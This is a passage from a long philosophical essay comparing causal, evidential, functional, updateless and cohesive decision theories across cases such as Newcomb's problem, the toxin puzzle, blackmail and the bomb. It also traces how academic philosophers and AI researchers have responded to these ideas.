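Retro Blackmail has the same structure, because the researcher predicts from the system's original code. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an updateless version of CDT still pays. Suppose the system's initial credence that the researcher will release the virus is 50%. A causal calculation uses this figure whatever strategy the system follows, so paying costs $50 million on average and refusing costs $75 million. An evidential cohesive system would treat installing the patch as a sign that the researcher's simulated program installs it too. It could then expect to lose almost nothing if it installs the patch and about $100 million if it doesn't.

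The result is different if the researcher reads the code that the system will actually use. The system's policy then helps cause the researcher's decision, and updateless CDT recommends refusing. Judging strategies from an earlier standpoint is therefore enough to resist ordinary blackmail, but it doesn't help a causal theorist when the prediction depends on something earlier than that standpoint.

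Spohn's verdict on Retro Blackmail is harder to settle. If the system makes its decision after the researcher obtains the code, the code influences both the decision and the prediction, as in Eells's graph, so the system should decline the patch. But Spohn allows that someone may have been committed all along and only discover it by deliberating. If the original code already contained a commitment to refuse, that commitment would be a cause of the researcher's prediction, and Spohn's method would favour refusing to pay.

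FDT doesn't need any causal route. Yudkowsky and Soares extend their comparison with calculators to show this. Two calculators would give the same answer to a sum even if humans had built one and aliens the other. So the player has the same reason to take one box whether the predictor worked out her decision function yesterday or before she was born.

How the predictor made his prediction does matter, though. Suppose he never considered the agent's reasoning and only checked her parents for a gene that inclines people to take one box. If he is still right 99% of the time, evidential cohesive theory recommends one box, because following that strategy is a sign that she has the gene. An FDT agent would treat the gene like the one that causes both smoking and cancer. The output of her decision function has no effect on her parents' genes, so she takes both boxes.

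CDT with binding treats predictors and genes differently, in much the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a follower of CDT who receives two offers: before the prediction, she can bind herself to one-boxing, and before any cancer develops, she can bind herself not to smoke. She accepts the first because it makes the million more likely, but refuses the second because smoking doesn't cause cancer in this story. FDT recommends one-boxing and smoking without either offer. By contrast, an evidential cohesive theorist who thinks that not smoking is a sign of good genes would give up smoking.

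### When the player already knows what she has won

In the transparent game, FDT can seem to require the player to disbelieve what she sees, because she sees the million but imagines the second box empty when she imagines taking both. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar worry about the ordinary game. An FDT agent there is almost sure that the box is full, since she knows she will take only that box, so she seems to have a reason to take both. They answer that she asks what would happen if her decision function had a different output, not what would happen if she took both boxes while everything else stayed the same. If the output were different, the predictor would probably have left the box empty. The same answer applies when the box is transparent.

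In Spohn's theory, the best choice depends on when the player decides. Before the prediction, she should decide to take one box whatever she sees, as in the ordinary game. She can't follow the best commitment in MacDermott and colleagues' version, which is to leave the thousand if the million is there and take it if the million is missing, because acting on what she sees would require another decision after looking. By then her decision can't influence the prediction, which has already been made, so she should take both boxes. Spohn's player can therefore get the million only if she decides before the prediction and doesn't decide again when she sees the money.

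The toxin puzzle is awkward for theories that evaluate strategies, because the payment depends on what you intend tonight, while a strategy settles what you do tomorrow. Evidential cohesive theory can easily connect the two, because people who drink the toxin have usually intended to. A strategy of drinking is therefore evidence that you will get a million dollars, though it also means a day's illness.

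Under causal cohesive theory, drinking belongs to the best strategy only if being disposed to drink helps to cause the intention to drink. Such an influence is plausible for someone who knows that she follows the theory. Kavka's difficulty was that a person expects to have no reason to drink when the time comes. But someone who is convinced that she should do what the best strategy prescribes, and who knows that it prescribes drinking, expects to drink and can sincerely intend to. This reasoning is circular, though not inconsistent, because it assumes that the best strategy prescribes drinking, which depends on the influence being explained. The verdict therefore depends on how strongly a person's strategy influences her intentions.

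For FDT, the closest case is Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the stranded hitchhiker, in which the driver is very good at detecting lies. They treat this as equivalent to the transparent game, so an FDT agent pays even after she is safe. Kavka's scanner resembles the driver if you form your intention by working out what you will decide tomorrow. You then run the same decision function tonight as you will in front of the toxin, and the scanner reads the result. If intentions arise in some other way, the scanner isn't reading the result of that function, and FDT gives no clear reason to drink.

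### When there is no predictor

Nobody predicts Eve's choices in Satan's Apple, so CDT without binding and Meacham's rules differ there only in whether she decides on one piece at a time or on the whole series at once.

Spohn allows a single decision to settle several acts. If it could settle infinitely many, Eve might make a single decision to stop after a million pieces. But his graphs are finite, so they don't cover that case. If she instead decides piece by piece, there is no last decision to work back from.

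FDT can give three different answers. According to the published formula, Eve chooses the output of her decision function for the offer in front of her, and each offer is a different input. If she thinks that changing one output leaves the others as they are, taking the piece is always better, and she ends up with −9, like a follower of CDT. If she thinks instead that whatever reasoning leads her to take this piece would lead her to take every other piece, then taking it means ending up with −9 and refusing it means 0, so she eats nothing.

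If she instead chooses a whole policy, as Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer, she can aim to take just the first million pieces. There is still no best policy, so she would need something like Meacham's permission to choose any policy that comes close enough. Yudkowsky and Soares say the choice between acts and policies matters in certain dilemmas with several agents. It may also matter for a single agent, as in Satan's Apple.

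### Is cohesive decision theory the same as updateless decision theory?

Meacham's evidential rule looks very much like updateless EDT. Both evaluate a whole way of responding to what happens by conditioning on the agent following it, using credences from before her observations. A case from Soares and Fallenstein illustrates the main advantage that both have over ordinary EDT.

They imagine a researcher who predicts an AI system perfectly and has found out whether a scandal is about to cost it $150 million. The system thinks this is only 0.4% likely. The researcher sends a letter asking for $100 million in only two cases, when there is no scandal and the system would pay, or when there is a scandal and the system wouldn't pay. The letter explains all this. Once it arrives, EDT recommends paying, even though the payment does nothing to prevent a scandal, because a system that pays can infer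 that there is no scandal and that it will lose $100 million rather than $150 million.

From the initial standpoint, a strategy of refusing costs an average of $0.6 million, which is 0.4% of $150 million. A strategy of paying costs an average of $100.2 million, which is the same $0.6 million plus 99.6% of $100 million. Evidential cohesive theory and updateless EDT therefore both recommend refusing, although, unlike CDT, they use evidence rather than causes.

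Meacham's strategies assign acts to decision problems, whereas the rules of MacDermott and colleagues assign acts to observations. If two series of observations left an agent with the same credences, utilities and options, her strategy would have to assign the same act after both, but a rule could assign different acts. A comprehensive strategy also covers every problem she might face, while each of MacDermott and colleagues' graphs covers only one. These differences rarely affect the cases philosophers argue about, so it seems fair to call the evidential version a form of updateless EDT.

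The causal version is updateless CDT only if a strategy exists early enough to influence the prediction. The rule does exist that early in MacDermott and colleagues' graph of the ordinary game, but Meacham's definition leaves open whether a strategy does.

Neither version includes the other main idea in Wei Dai's UDT, which is that one procedure may run in several places, so an agent who decides its output decides what happens in all of them. The omission matters most for the causal version, under which two identical programs defect and the system in Retro Blackmail pays.

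The evidential version usually does well without the idea that an agent controls its algorithm. If a program cooperates, that is excellent evidence that its copy does too, whether or not the program models itself as controlling both. Scott Garrabrant had earlier classified decision theories partly by whether the agent imagines controlling an algorithm or a physical action. MacDermott and colleagues drop this distinction because it seems to make no difference to an evidential theorist. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems like the smoking gene, which some philosophers consider poorly defined.

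Updateless EDT also has a practical advantage, because the correlations it needs can be estimated by observing similar agents. To estimate what CDT needs, one could in principle assign acts to such agents at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For updateless CDT, one could assign rules instead. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would show what would happen if a piece of code gave a different result everywhere.

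Dai's theory, UDT, is difficult to classify. MacDermott and colleagues report that he intended it to be evidential, but they prefer to group it with FDT because it seems to differ from updateless EDT about smoking. If they are right, cohesive decision theory shares UDT's standpoint and its choice of whole strategies, but not its explanation of why the player's choice matches the prediction.

Meacham's global rule doesn't fill the gap, because nothing in its definition requires two copies of a program to receive the same strategy. Selfish copies can therefore both end up defecting, just as two selfish people can. If a program treated its decision as settling the output of their shared code, defecting while its copy cooperates would not be among its options, because the code returns the same answer in both places.

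## Whether a commitment worth making is a reason to act when none was made

Most of these disagreements depend on whether a person has a reason to perform an act because she would have benefited from being committed to it. In the disputed cases, the commitment would have led others to treat her better, but she never made it, and the act will now only make her worse off. Meacham's rule and FDT often recommend the act anyway, while Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne see no reason for it. The inference from the benefit of commitment to a reason to act needs a further premise, since being committed can have good effects that the act itself lacks.

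### Dispositions, resolutions and plans

The philosopher David Gauthier offered such a premise in *Morals by Agreement*, his 1986 book on rational cooperation. He holds that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He counts a disposition as rational if a person can expect at least as much utility from having it as from having any other. As Stephen Darwall explains Gauthier's starting point, people who always maximise their own utility tend to do worse by their own standard than people who accept a different theory. Others will often make a mutually beneficial agreement only with someone who will keep it, so Gauthier recommends *constrained maximisation*, which means keeping such agreements even when breaking them would bring more utility.

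Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, restates this premise so that it covers more than bargaining. In the restated version, a person should perform an act if the best plan at some earlier time included it. Greene points out that this leaves the earlier time unspecified. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box, and afterwards it is to take two.

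By 1993 Gauthier had retreated to the view that a person should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves her better off than if she had never committed herself to it. The desert hitchhiker's plan to pay the driver passes this test, because paying is better than dying of thirst. A plan to retaliate against an attacker who ignores a threat fails it, because retaliating only adds to the victim's losses. Greene objects that someone who follows the revised view does badly in cases involving threats, since a good predictor can tell that she won't carry out her own.

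For Edward McClennen, an earlier plan gives a person a reason to act only if she actually resolved to follow it. His resolute chooser sees that a plan is best, resolves to follow it, and later acts on that resolve. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she hears about the game only when the boxes are in front of her. She has had no chance to resolve anything, so on McClennen's theory she should take both boxes.

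McClennen did allow a weaker requirement. In *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, Adrian Piper cites a footnote in which he lets a person treat as relevant what she *would* have resolved if she had considered the matter. This is close to Meacham's rule, but McClennen's main defence of resolute choice doesn't cover such cases. He argues that planning saves resources the person values both when she plans and when she acts, and that breaking a resolve leaves her worse off from both standpoints. This second point doesn't apply to someone who never made a resolve. Piper thinks one can detach resolute choice from these practical benefits and treat it as a law of rationality in Kant's sense, a conclusion McClennen resisted.

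Michael Bratman's planning theory concerns when people should form intentions and when they should reconsider them. Plans help people with limited time to coordinate their own actions and fit in with others, but a plan is of little use if the person who made it keeps reconsidering it. These are benefits of plans that people actually have, and a player who had never heard of the boxes has no plan about them to keep.

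### The toxin puzzle with and without the intention

Suppose that last night you managed to form the intention to drink Kavka's toxin. The million is in your account and the vial is in front of you. On Gauthier's original view, you should drink if the disposition that earned you the money was the best one to have. You should also drink on his later view, because you are better off with a million dollars and a day's illness than you would have been without the intention. A resolute chooser drinks because she resolved to. Bratman's theory gives less clear support for drinking, because you have plenty of time, nobody is relying on you, and reconsidering takes almost no effort.

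Now suppose that you formed no intention and your account is empty. It would have paid you to be committed to drinking, but drinking now would be pointless, and none of these theories recommends it. A defender of Meacham's rule can agree. If forming an intention is something a strategy can cover, you could follow a strategy of intending to drink tonight and drinking tomorrow only if you did. It earns as much as drinking regardless, and it spares you the illness if you never formed the intention. (Kavka would doubt that you can form an intention by choosing a strategy.)

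The step from a worthwhile commitment to a reason to act has to be more careful than "do whatever it would have been best to commit to", because the best commitment may have made an exception for the situation you are in. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the best commitment can't make this exception. The player finds the million only if she is someone who leaves the thousand when she sees the million, and the uncommitted player is now in that situation.

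### Greene's experiments on decision theories

Gauthier, McClennen and Meacham all want a closer connection between rationality and success than the standard theories offer. Greene calls their views "success-first" and tries to supply the justification he thinks they lack. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests medicines. An experiment measures how one variable depends on another. Here the dependent variable is how well people do, but the experimenter still has to choose what to vary.

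If an experimenter varies people's *acts* and holds everything else fixed, everyone who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 richer than if they had taken one. If she instead varies their *decision theory* and lets the predictor respond, those whose theory recommends taking one box usually get $1 million. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that someone who cares only about causal effects can still take one box, even if it is transparent.

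He also stipulates that the people in the experiment have accurate beliefs and unlimited capacity to calculate, and that nobody rewards or punishes them simply for the theory they hold. A demon who kills followers of CDT therefore doesn't count against CDT. Rejecting CDT because of the demon would be like rejecting a flu treatment because somebody poisoned all the patients who received it. The last condition still allows Newcomb's predictor, as does Yudkowsky's test of fairness.

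Greene borrows part of his outlook from the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought that the best rule people can find for coordinating is a rational one, whatever its justification. If two people in separate rooms win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, they succeed half the time by choosing at random. Most people say "heads" and do better. This example doesn't test the disputed step, though, because once you expect your partner to say "heads", saying it is also your best act.

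Greene's main reason for varying theories is that rationality shouldn't be a handicap. If people have the same goals, beliefs, abilities and luck, it is natural to think that those who do best are the most rational. This argument, unlike McClennen's, covers people who never made a commitment, because they too have some way of making decisions.

A causal theorist can accept the results of both experiments and deny that the second bears on the player's choice, because it measures the effects of having had a theory when the predictor made his prediction. Similarly, a vaccine trial shows that it is good to have had the vaccine before an infection, but gives an infected person no reason to take it now. Varying theories to settle what to *do* assumes the point in dispute, that the benefit of having had a theory earlier is a reason to act on it now.

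Greene also acknowledges a limit to his argument. If the predictor acted before the player was born, her decision theory can't have influenced the predictor. An experiment comparing one-boxers and two-boxers would then test whatever produced these people, which Greene doesn't think is a test of their rationality.

### Parfit's reply and Schwarz's blackmailer

Derek Parfit replied to Gauthier that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. A disposition's benefits are a reason to acquire it, but they don't make every act it leads to rational.

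Schwarz's blackmail case in *On Functional Decision Theory* illustrates the reply. Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and considers blackmailing him. If he refused and exposed her, they would both suffer, and he would lose more than if he paid. She expects him to be rational, so she makes the demand. If she had thought him irrational enough to expose her, she would have left him alone, so Donald would have done well to become that irrational beforehand. On Parfit's view, this gives him no reason to expose her once she has made the demand.

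Schwarz then considers a case with a lower price, in which you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer predicts people extremely well but sometimes makes mistakes, and you are certain that you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, and that FDT's advice to refuse is "insane". People who refuse get fewer demands, but you have already received yours. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

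Schwarz also points out that people who refuse to pay may do better over a whole life, because blackmailers avoid them, but that among people who face the same demand, those who pay do much better. A reader objected that a perfect predictor would never blackmail someone who refuses, so the comparison that favours paying could never arise. Schwarz answered that his predictors are fallible. He prefers to compare theories by their results over a wide range of decision problems, no matter how people came to face them, whereas Greene's experiments take into account how people came to face them. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the right one, so success can't settle the dispute until the two sides agree on how to measure it.

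Schwarz suggests another way to get most of the benefits. If Donald were proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission, CDT itself would recommend refusing, and blackmailers would avoid him too. An engineer could give a machine such preferences without changing its decision theory. So refusing blackmail could be a useful trait without being rational for someone who cares only about his losses. These preferences would not make anyone leave the thousand dollars in the transparent game, though Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise.

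Another of his cases counts against FDT but not against the step. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have them. But committing himself to have children could never have influenced his father, so he wouldn't have benefited from making that commitment.

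### Plans that are rational to choose but not to carry out

In the post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* (September 2021), Schwarz describes a game in which an attractive form of CDT violates the principle that if a plan is rational to choose, then carrying it out is rational too, at least if nothing unexpected happens on the way. It is tempting to use this principle to support the step.

A transparent box is empty, and an opaque box contains $100 if a predictor forecast that you would take only that box. You may take one box, take both, or toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor always foresees which of these you choose, but she can't foresee how the coin lands. You then bet on whether she correctly forecast how many boxes you took. A bet that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that she was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table gives the average payoff of each plan.

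| Plan | She forecast one box | She forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "right" | $75 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 | $25 |

Suppose you must choose a whole plan at the start. If you settle on taking one box and betting "right", you can be sure she forecast one box, and then taking two boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $175 instead of $125. Every other plan without the coin has a similar problem, because settling on it gives you reason to prefer a different plan. If you settle on tossing the coin and betting "wrong", each forecast is equally likely, and the plan is worth $75 on average. No other plan is then worth more, so this is the plan to choose.

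If you instead make the two choices separately, you can take one box, confident that it contains $100, and then bet that the predictor was right, leaving with $125. Schwarz thinks CDT should recommend this if it favours the best of the options that remain attractive once you have chosen them. On that version, you shouldn't carry out the plan you would have chosen at the start, and you would do better not to bind yourself to a plan at that point, even if you could. A more permissive version of CDT, which accepts any option that remains attractive once chosen, also allows you to carry out the original plan.

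The game removes a principle that seemed to support the disputed step, but it isn't a counterexample to the step itself, because this commitment would not have been worth making. In the comments on Schwarz's post, Dmitri Gallow describes a game in which a commitment is worth making. You choose one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next in the sequence, with A following C. A reliable predictor has forecast which box you will end up with. She left that box empty, put $100 in the next one and put a bill for $100 in the one before.

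Let *x* be your credence that you will keep your first box. Keeping it is worth 100*x* − 100 dollars, and exchanging it is worth 100*x* − 60. So CDT recommends paying for the exchange whatever *x* is, and you will probably receive an empty box and end up $60 poorer. If you had bound yourself to keep your first box, you would probably have broken even. Schwarz replied that you should keep your box if the predictor can't foresee how you will resolve your indecision. He agreed that CDT requires the exchange if the predictor can foresee this, and called the case worrying. He could still defend the exchange as Parfit defends Donald's payment, but he would have to accept that a causal theorist then pays $60 for a box she can predict will be empty.

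### A bomb in the left-hand box

The philosopher William MacAskill objects with a case in which taking the step would be fatal. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take it. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your actions again.

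CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. MacAskill argues that FDT recommends the left box, because if your algorithm's output were "left", the simulation's output would have been "left" too, and there would be no bomb. He thinks any plausible theory should satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that you should choose the act with the highest utility when you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you.

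Someone might have committed herself to taking the left box because a policy of taking the right box costs $100 every time, while a policy of taking the left box costs nothing unless the predictor errs, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴. If burning to death is as bad as losing *L* dollars, the expected cost of the left-box policy is *L* × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, which is less than $100 as long as *L* is below 10²⁶. People accept a larger risk of death when they drive across town to save less than $100.

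This makes the commitment reasonable, but it doesn't show that you should burn to death when you made no commitment and can avoid it for $100. Someone driving across town can't learn how the trip will end and then avoid the risk, whereas here you can see the bomb and still take the other box. Under Gauthier's later test, you should also take the right-hand box, because carrying out the policy would leave you far worse off than if you had never adopted it.

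In another comment on MacAskill's post, Wei Dai points out that the story doesn't specify what the simulated person sees. If she sees no bomb, the best policy is to take the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left one contains a bomb. UDT then recommends the right box too, so the case counts against UDT only if the simulated person also sees a bomb. But then seeing one doesn't tell you whether you are the real person or the simulation, and the certainty that MacAskill's principle requires is harder to justify. That certainty would be justified again if the predictor didn't need a conscious simulation.

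### How far back may the standpoint lie?

Counterfactual Mugging raises the same question without involving anything horrific. Before the toss, a policy of paying $100 on heads was worth having because it would earn $10,000 on tails. But the coin has landed heads, so the person whom the predictor asks for $100 has gained nothing from her policy and never will. By contrast, the player who sees a million dollars in the second box can at least regard the thousand she leaves as the price of the million. Gauthier's later test recommends leaving the thousand if the player was committed to leaving it, but it never recommends paying the mugger.

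The case also lets us vary the standpoint from which we assess commitment. If the predictor will toss the coin tomorrow, a person who hears of the game today has an ordinary causal reason to bind herself to paying. If he tossed it a century ago and keeps the result secret, she still has a reason to bind herself, because as far as she knows it may have landed tails. If she has always known that it landed heads, she has never had any reason to bind herself. Paying then looks worthwhile only from a standpoint that leaves out her evidence, such as that of Meacham's ur-priors.

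Another version of the case replaces the coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a very distant digit of π is odd. Someone who can't calculate the digit may think odd and even equally likely, and from her standpoint paying is the better policy. But an ideal reasoner would never have been uncertain about the digit, and the other result was never possible. To recommend paying, a theory has to start from credences that leave out some mathematics as well as some evidence. Demski sees this as part of the problem of specifying a prior for UDT.

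Greene finds a similar problem with dates. Suppose the predictor acts at noon on 1 July 2017. On the causal version of Meacham's rule, one-boxing is the better strategy for someone located before that time, and two-boxing is better for someone located after it. Someone without any evidence doesn't know whether she is before or after the prediction. If the predictor is almost perfect, one-boxing is better for her as long as her credence that she is before it is above 0.1%, because 0.001 × $1,000,000 equals the $1,000 she gives up. Greene sees no good way to determine what this credence should be.

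The step from "you would have bound yourself" to "you have a reason to act as if you had" gets weaker as the imagined standpoint moves further from the person's actual situation. Someone who would have bound herself if she had heard about the problem yesterday missed a real chance, and it is easy to see why she might want to make up for it. No real person has been in a position to bind herself while knowing no facts, no dates and little arithmetic. A theory may still use such a standpoint, but it can't draw much support from the way people think about promises and resolutions.

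### One question or two?

MacAskill's own proposal accepts that commitments can be valuable without inferring that a commitment worth making is a reason to act when none was made. He suggests applying expected utility to anything one can evaluate, including acts, dispositions and rules. On the causal version of this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even when it is best to be someone who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person you are. MacAskill dislikes the phrase "rational irrationality" for such cases, since the disposition to cooperate is rational and only the act it produces is irrational.

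He adds that CDT and EDT evaluate acts, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares mostly discuss which procedure an agent does best to run. If so, the theories aren't rivals. Because nobody could do the calculations, the best procedure for a real person would be a collection of rules of thumb suited to the world she lives in, rather than anything resembling these theories.

This is Parfit's reply in a more general form. It explains how each side can be right about something, but it doesn't give the uncommitted player any reason to leave the thousand dollars. MacAskill's answer to her question about what to do is to take both boxes, and the advice about what sort of person to become comes too late to help her.

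Demski rejects this way of dividing the subject. In a comment on MacAskill's post, he proposes that every decision problem should be stated with a well-specified way of putting agents into it. The bomb story refers to other ways things could have gone, so he thinks one may evaluate an agent's policy using the chances of all of them. MacAskill had objected that earlier credences can mislead. Someone who once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answers that "choose whichever you turn out to like" is the best policy even by her earlier credences. That is correct, but it doesn't help with the bomb, where the best policy ignores what the agent would now prefer.

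In a later essay, Demski distinguishes advising a person who has certain beliefs from designing a procedure and seeing how it performs. A designer has to know how an agent would come to face a choice. For example, a two-boxing procedure in the transparent game will usually find the million missing. He also argues that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, much as a heart and teeth serve the same animal. Good advice shouldn't set some of these decisions against the others. Someone who pays the blackmailer may gain at that moment, but her willingness to pay brings the demands that she has to deal with in her other decisions.

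This is the most direct reply to the objection. It gives the uncommitted player a reason to act now that doesn't depend on a promise, and it explains why the act and the policy shouldn't be judged separately. Its weak point is the shared purpose, because the person looking at the bomb would have to care about saving $100 in situations she knows are not hers, and care enough to burn for it. Demski concedes that an agent may care specifically about good results in the real world, and so may refuse to pay the mugger.

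### Loyalty to a past self, and concern for the actual world

In a July 2026 post, Schmied treats these recommendations as cooperation with one's past self. Schmied recommends making a single "great commitment" as soon as possible to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. Someone who has made this commitment might stand in front of the bomb, believe that taking the left box is irrational by ordinary standards, and still feel unable to betray her earlier self.

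People do keep resolutions in this way, and the proposal gives someone who has made the great commitment a reason that Parfit's reply doesn't address. But it changes the case, because it gives no reason to a person who never made the commitment. Making the commitment also raises Kavka's difficulty about forming an intention for the sake of its benefits. Schmied regards it as an empirical question whether people could keep such a commitment when their lives were at stake.

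Wei Dai suggests that the disagreement is partly about values. Most people care especially about what happens to them in the situation they are actually in. UDT cannot represent this concern, because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking any position in them as "mine". Suppose that you see the bomb and don't know whether you are real or simulated. If you care only about yourself, you may reason that a simulated person's choice won't hurt her, while a real person who takes the left box will burn. You should then take the right box. If you care equally about everyone the choice affects, you may take the left box, because if you are the simulation, your choice saves the real person $100.

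The same difference appears in Counterfactual Mugging. Someone who cares about the $10,000 she would get if the coin had landed tails, in proportion to the probability of tails before the toss, gets more of what she wants by paying. She therefore doesn't need the premise that a commitment worth making is a reason to act. Someone who cares only about what happens given how the coin actually landed has no such reason to pay, and UDT doesn't show that she ought to have one. Dai is unsure whether special concern for one's actual situation is justified, though he thinks it is probably irrelevant or undesirable in an AI.

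## How philosophers and AI researchers received these arguments

Dai made these remarks about values in a LessWrong discussion, where he had wondered why academic philosophers had neither taken up his ideas nor arrived at them independently. He suggested that academia had blind spots. A commenter who knew the philosophical literature replied that philosophers had published similar ideas, including Meacham's cohesive decision theory and McClennen's resolute choice. Another commenter asked how large LessWrong's own blind spots were.

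Both sides were partly right. Meacham's rule appeared in his May 2009 draft, about three months before Dai posted his proposal, and Spohn had published an early form of his argument in 2003. Dai thought he had probably come across both philosophers' papers and forgotten them. But he maintained that nobody in academic philosophy had combined the two main parts of UDT, which are choosing a policy without conditioning on one's observations and treating one's decision as the output of an algorithm that may also run elsewhere.

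One participant concluded that cohesive decision theory was "basically original UDT". Dai said it seemed equivalent to updateless EDT or updateless CDT, depending on the version, but pointed out that it lacks UDT's picture of the agent as an algorithm. He was right to make this distinction, because two identical programs that follow the causal version of Meacham's rule both defect.

The commenter also suggested that combining Meacham's choice of whole strategies with Spohn's version of CDT gives roughly FDT. This works for a predictor who responds to the player's decision, but not for two copies of a program in separate rooms, which would both defect under Spohn's method.

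### What later work takes from Meacham

An online index of philosophy papers lists 30 citations of Meacham's paper. He wrote it mainly to attack the Binding Principle, but authors who connect him with AI research usually cite him for a different point. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, cites him along with Yudkowsky, Greene, and Soares and Fallenstein for the point that CDT and EDT don't recommend themselves. Oesterheld infers that even someone convinced of one of these theories wouldn't want an AI to use it, though she might leave the AI to change itself. Meacham's own result is narrower, because he found that both theories do recommend themselves if the agent can bind herself, and a program that can rewrite its own code can often do that.

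Isaacs and Levinstein use Meacham's positive theory, cohesive decision theory, to argue that Newcomb's problem can't establish Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news. They need theories that recommend one-boxing for a reason other than managing the news, and they offer Meacham's theory and FDT.

Their case for FDT starts from a common formula for CDT and EDT. Let *A* be an act, *C* the factors it causally influences and *K* all the other factors. The value of the act under CDT is

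Σ Pr(*K*) Σ Pr(*C* | *K*, *A*) · u(*K*, *C*, *A*)

where the outer sum runs over *K* and the inner one over *C*. EDT replaces Pr(*K*) with Pr(*K* | *A*), so it counts what the act indicates about things it can't affect. FDT keeps CDT's formula but puts into *C* everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure, including the prediction. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that a causal theorist can accuse FDT of using the wrong counterfactuals or bad metaphysics, but not of managing the news.

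They name cohesive decision theory in their introduction and explain it in a footnote in terms of a hypothetical earlier plan. The comparison with FDT is reasonable only when such a plan could have influenced the prediction.

Isaacs and Levinstein also discuss a binding case much like Yudkowsky and Soares's blindfold case. A follower of EDT pays experimenters $1 not to tell her what is in the opaque box before she chooses. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is a weaker objection to EDT than their own case, in which John pays to rig a light. The player would prefer to commit her later self to taking one box. Since she can't, she pays a small fee to stop that self from making a choice she now thinks is worse, whereas John gets only less alarming news for his dollar.

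The two philosophers also mention Soares and Fallenstein's example of a letter about a scandal. They think it supports the charge against EDT too, but they prefer John's case because it needs no exotic predictor. So philosophers have discussed at least one of the AI researchers' examples. Personal contact may be part of the reason, since Levinstein also wrote a paper on FDT with Soares.

The commenter on Dai's thread thought that philosophers rarely discuss cohesive decision theory, perhaps because of how Meacham presented it. Meacham uses it mainly to refute the claim that agents who can't bind themselves will meet disaster whatever decision rule they follow, and he leaves its independent interest to a footnote. This explanation is a conjecture, but it is supported by Meacham's abstract, which summarises his case against the Binding Principle without mentioning his own decision theory. The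 theory's change of name may also have contributed. One online abstract of Isaacs and Levinstein's paper still has "Committal Decision Theory", the name from Meacham's draft, where the journal version has "Cohesive". MIRI's researchers nevertheless found Meacham's paper and cited it.

### What later work takes from Spohn

As of May 2026, Crossref, a registry of academic publications, listed 17 citations of Spohn's 2012 paper. The MaRDI portal, a German index of mathematical research, lists five papers that cite Spohn. One is about revising beliefs. Stern's paper on intervention and Liu and Price's paper on deliberation mention him only briefly. The other two are Oesterheld's paper and Li and Zenker's *Newcomb's problem isn't a choice dilemma*.

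Oesterheld considers an AI that tries to get the highest possible scores for its acts from an overseer. This is a model of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. The AI uses a decision theory to choose the act with the highest expected score, and the overseer uses one to estimate how much good the act did. Oesterheld asks which of the two theories determines what the AI does in Newcomb's problem.

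Whether the AI's or the overseer's decision theory determines the AI's choice depends on what the overseer can see. If the overseer sees how much money the AI has won, the score reflects the money and the overseer's theory makes no difference. An AI that follows EDT then takes one box, and an AI that follows CDT takes both. If the money instead goes into a hidden investment, the overseer sees only how many boxes the AI took. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an overseer who follows EDT then scores one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Even an AI that follows CDT then takes one box, because its act causes the score. An overseer who follows CDT always scores two-boxing $1,000 higher, so even an AI that follows EDT takes both.

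Oesterheld says the results extend easily to theories that modify the causal graph, such as Spohn's. In a footnote, Oesterheld groups Spohn with Yudkowsky as proposing to change the definition of causality so that dependence between two copies of a program counts as causation. This describes Yudkowsky better than Spohn, whose graphs have no node for an abstract computation shared by two copies. Before scoring the AI's act, an overseer who followed Spohn would have to find out whether the AI's decision had influenced the predictor.

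Li and Zenker also list Spohn among those who take one box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. That is the evidential theorist's reason, and it doesn't quite fit Spohn, who claims to justify one-boxing "within the confines of causal decision theory".

Li and Zenker argue that Newcomb's story leaves out causal information. Let C be the player's choice and F the forecast. In their account, one-boxers calculate the joint probability P(C, F) as P(C) · P(F | C), so that the forecast depends on the choice. Two-boxers calculate it as P(F) · P(C | F) and add that the choice is independent of the forecast, so that P(C | F) = P(C). But a forecast can't be both accurate and independent of the choice. Li and Zenker conclude that the two sides are describing different games, each with a clear answer, and that the dilemma disappears once we specify which game we are playing.

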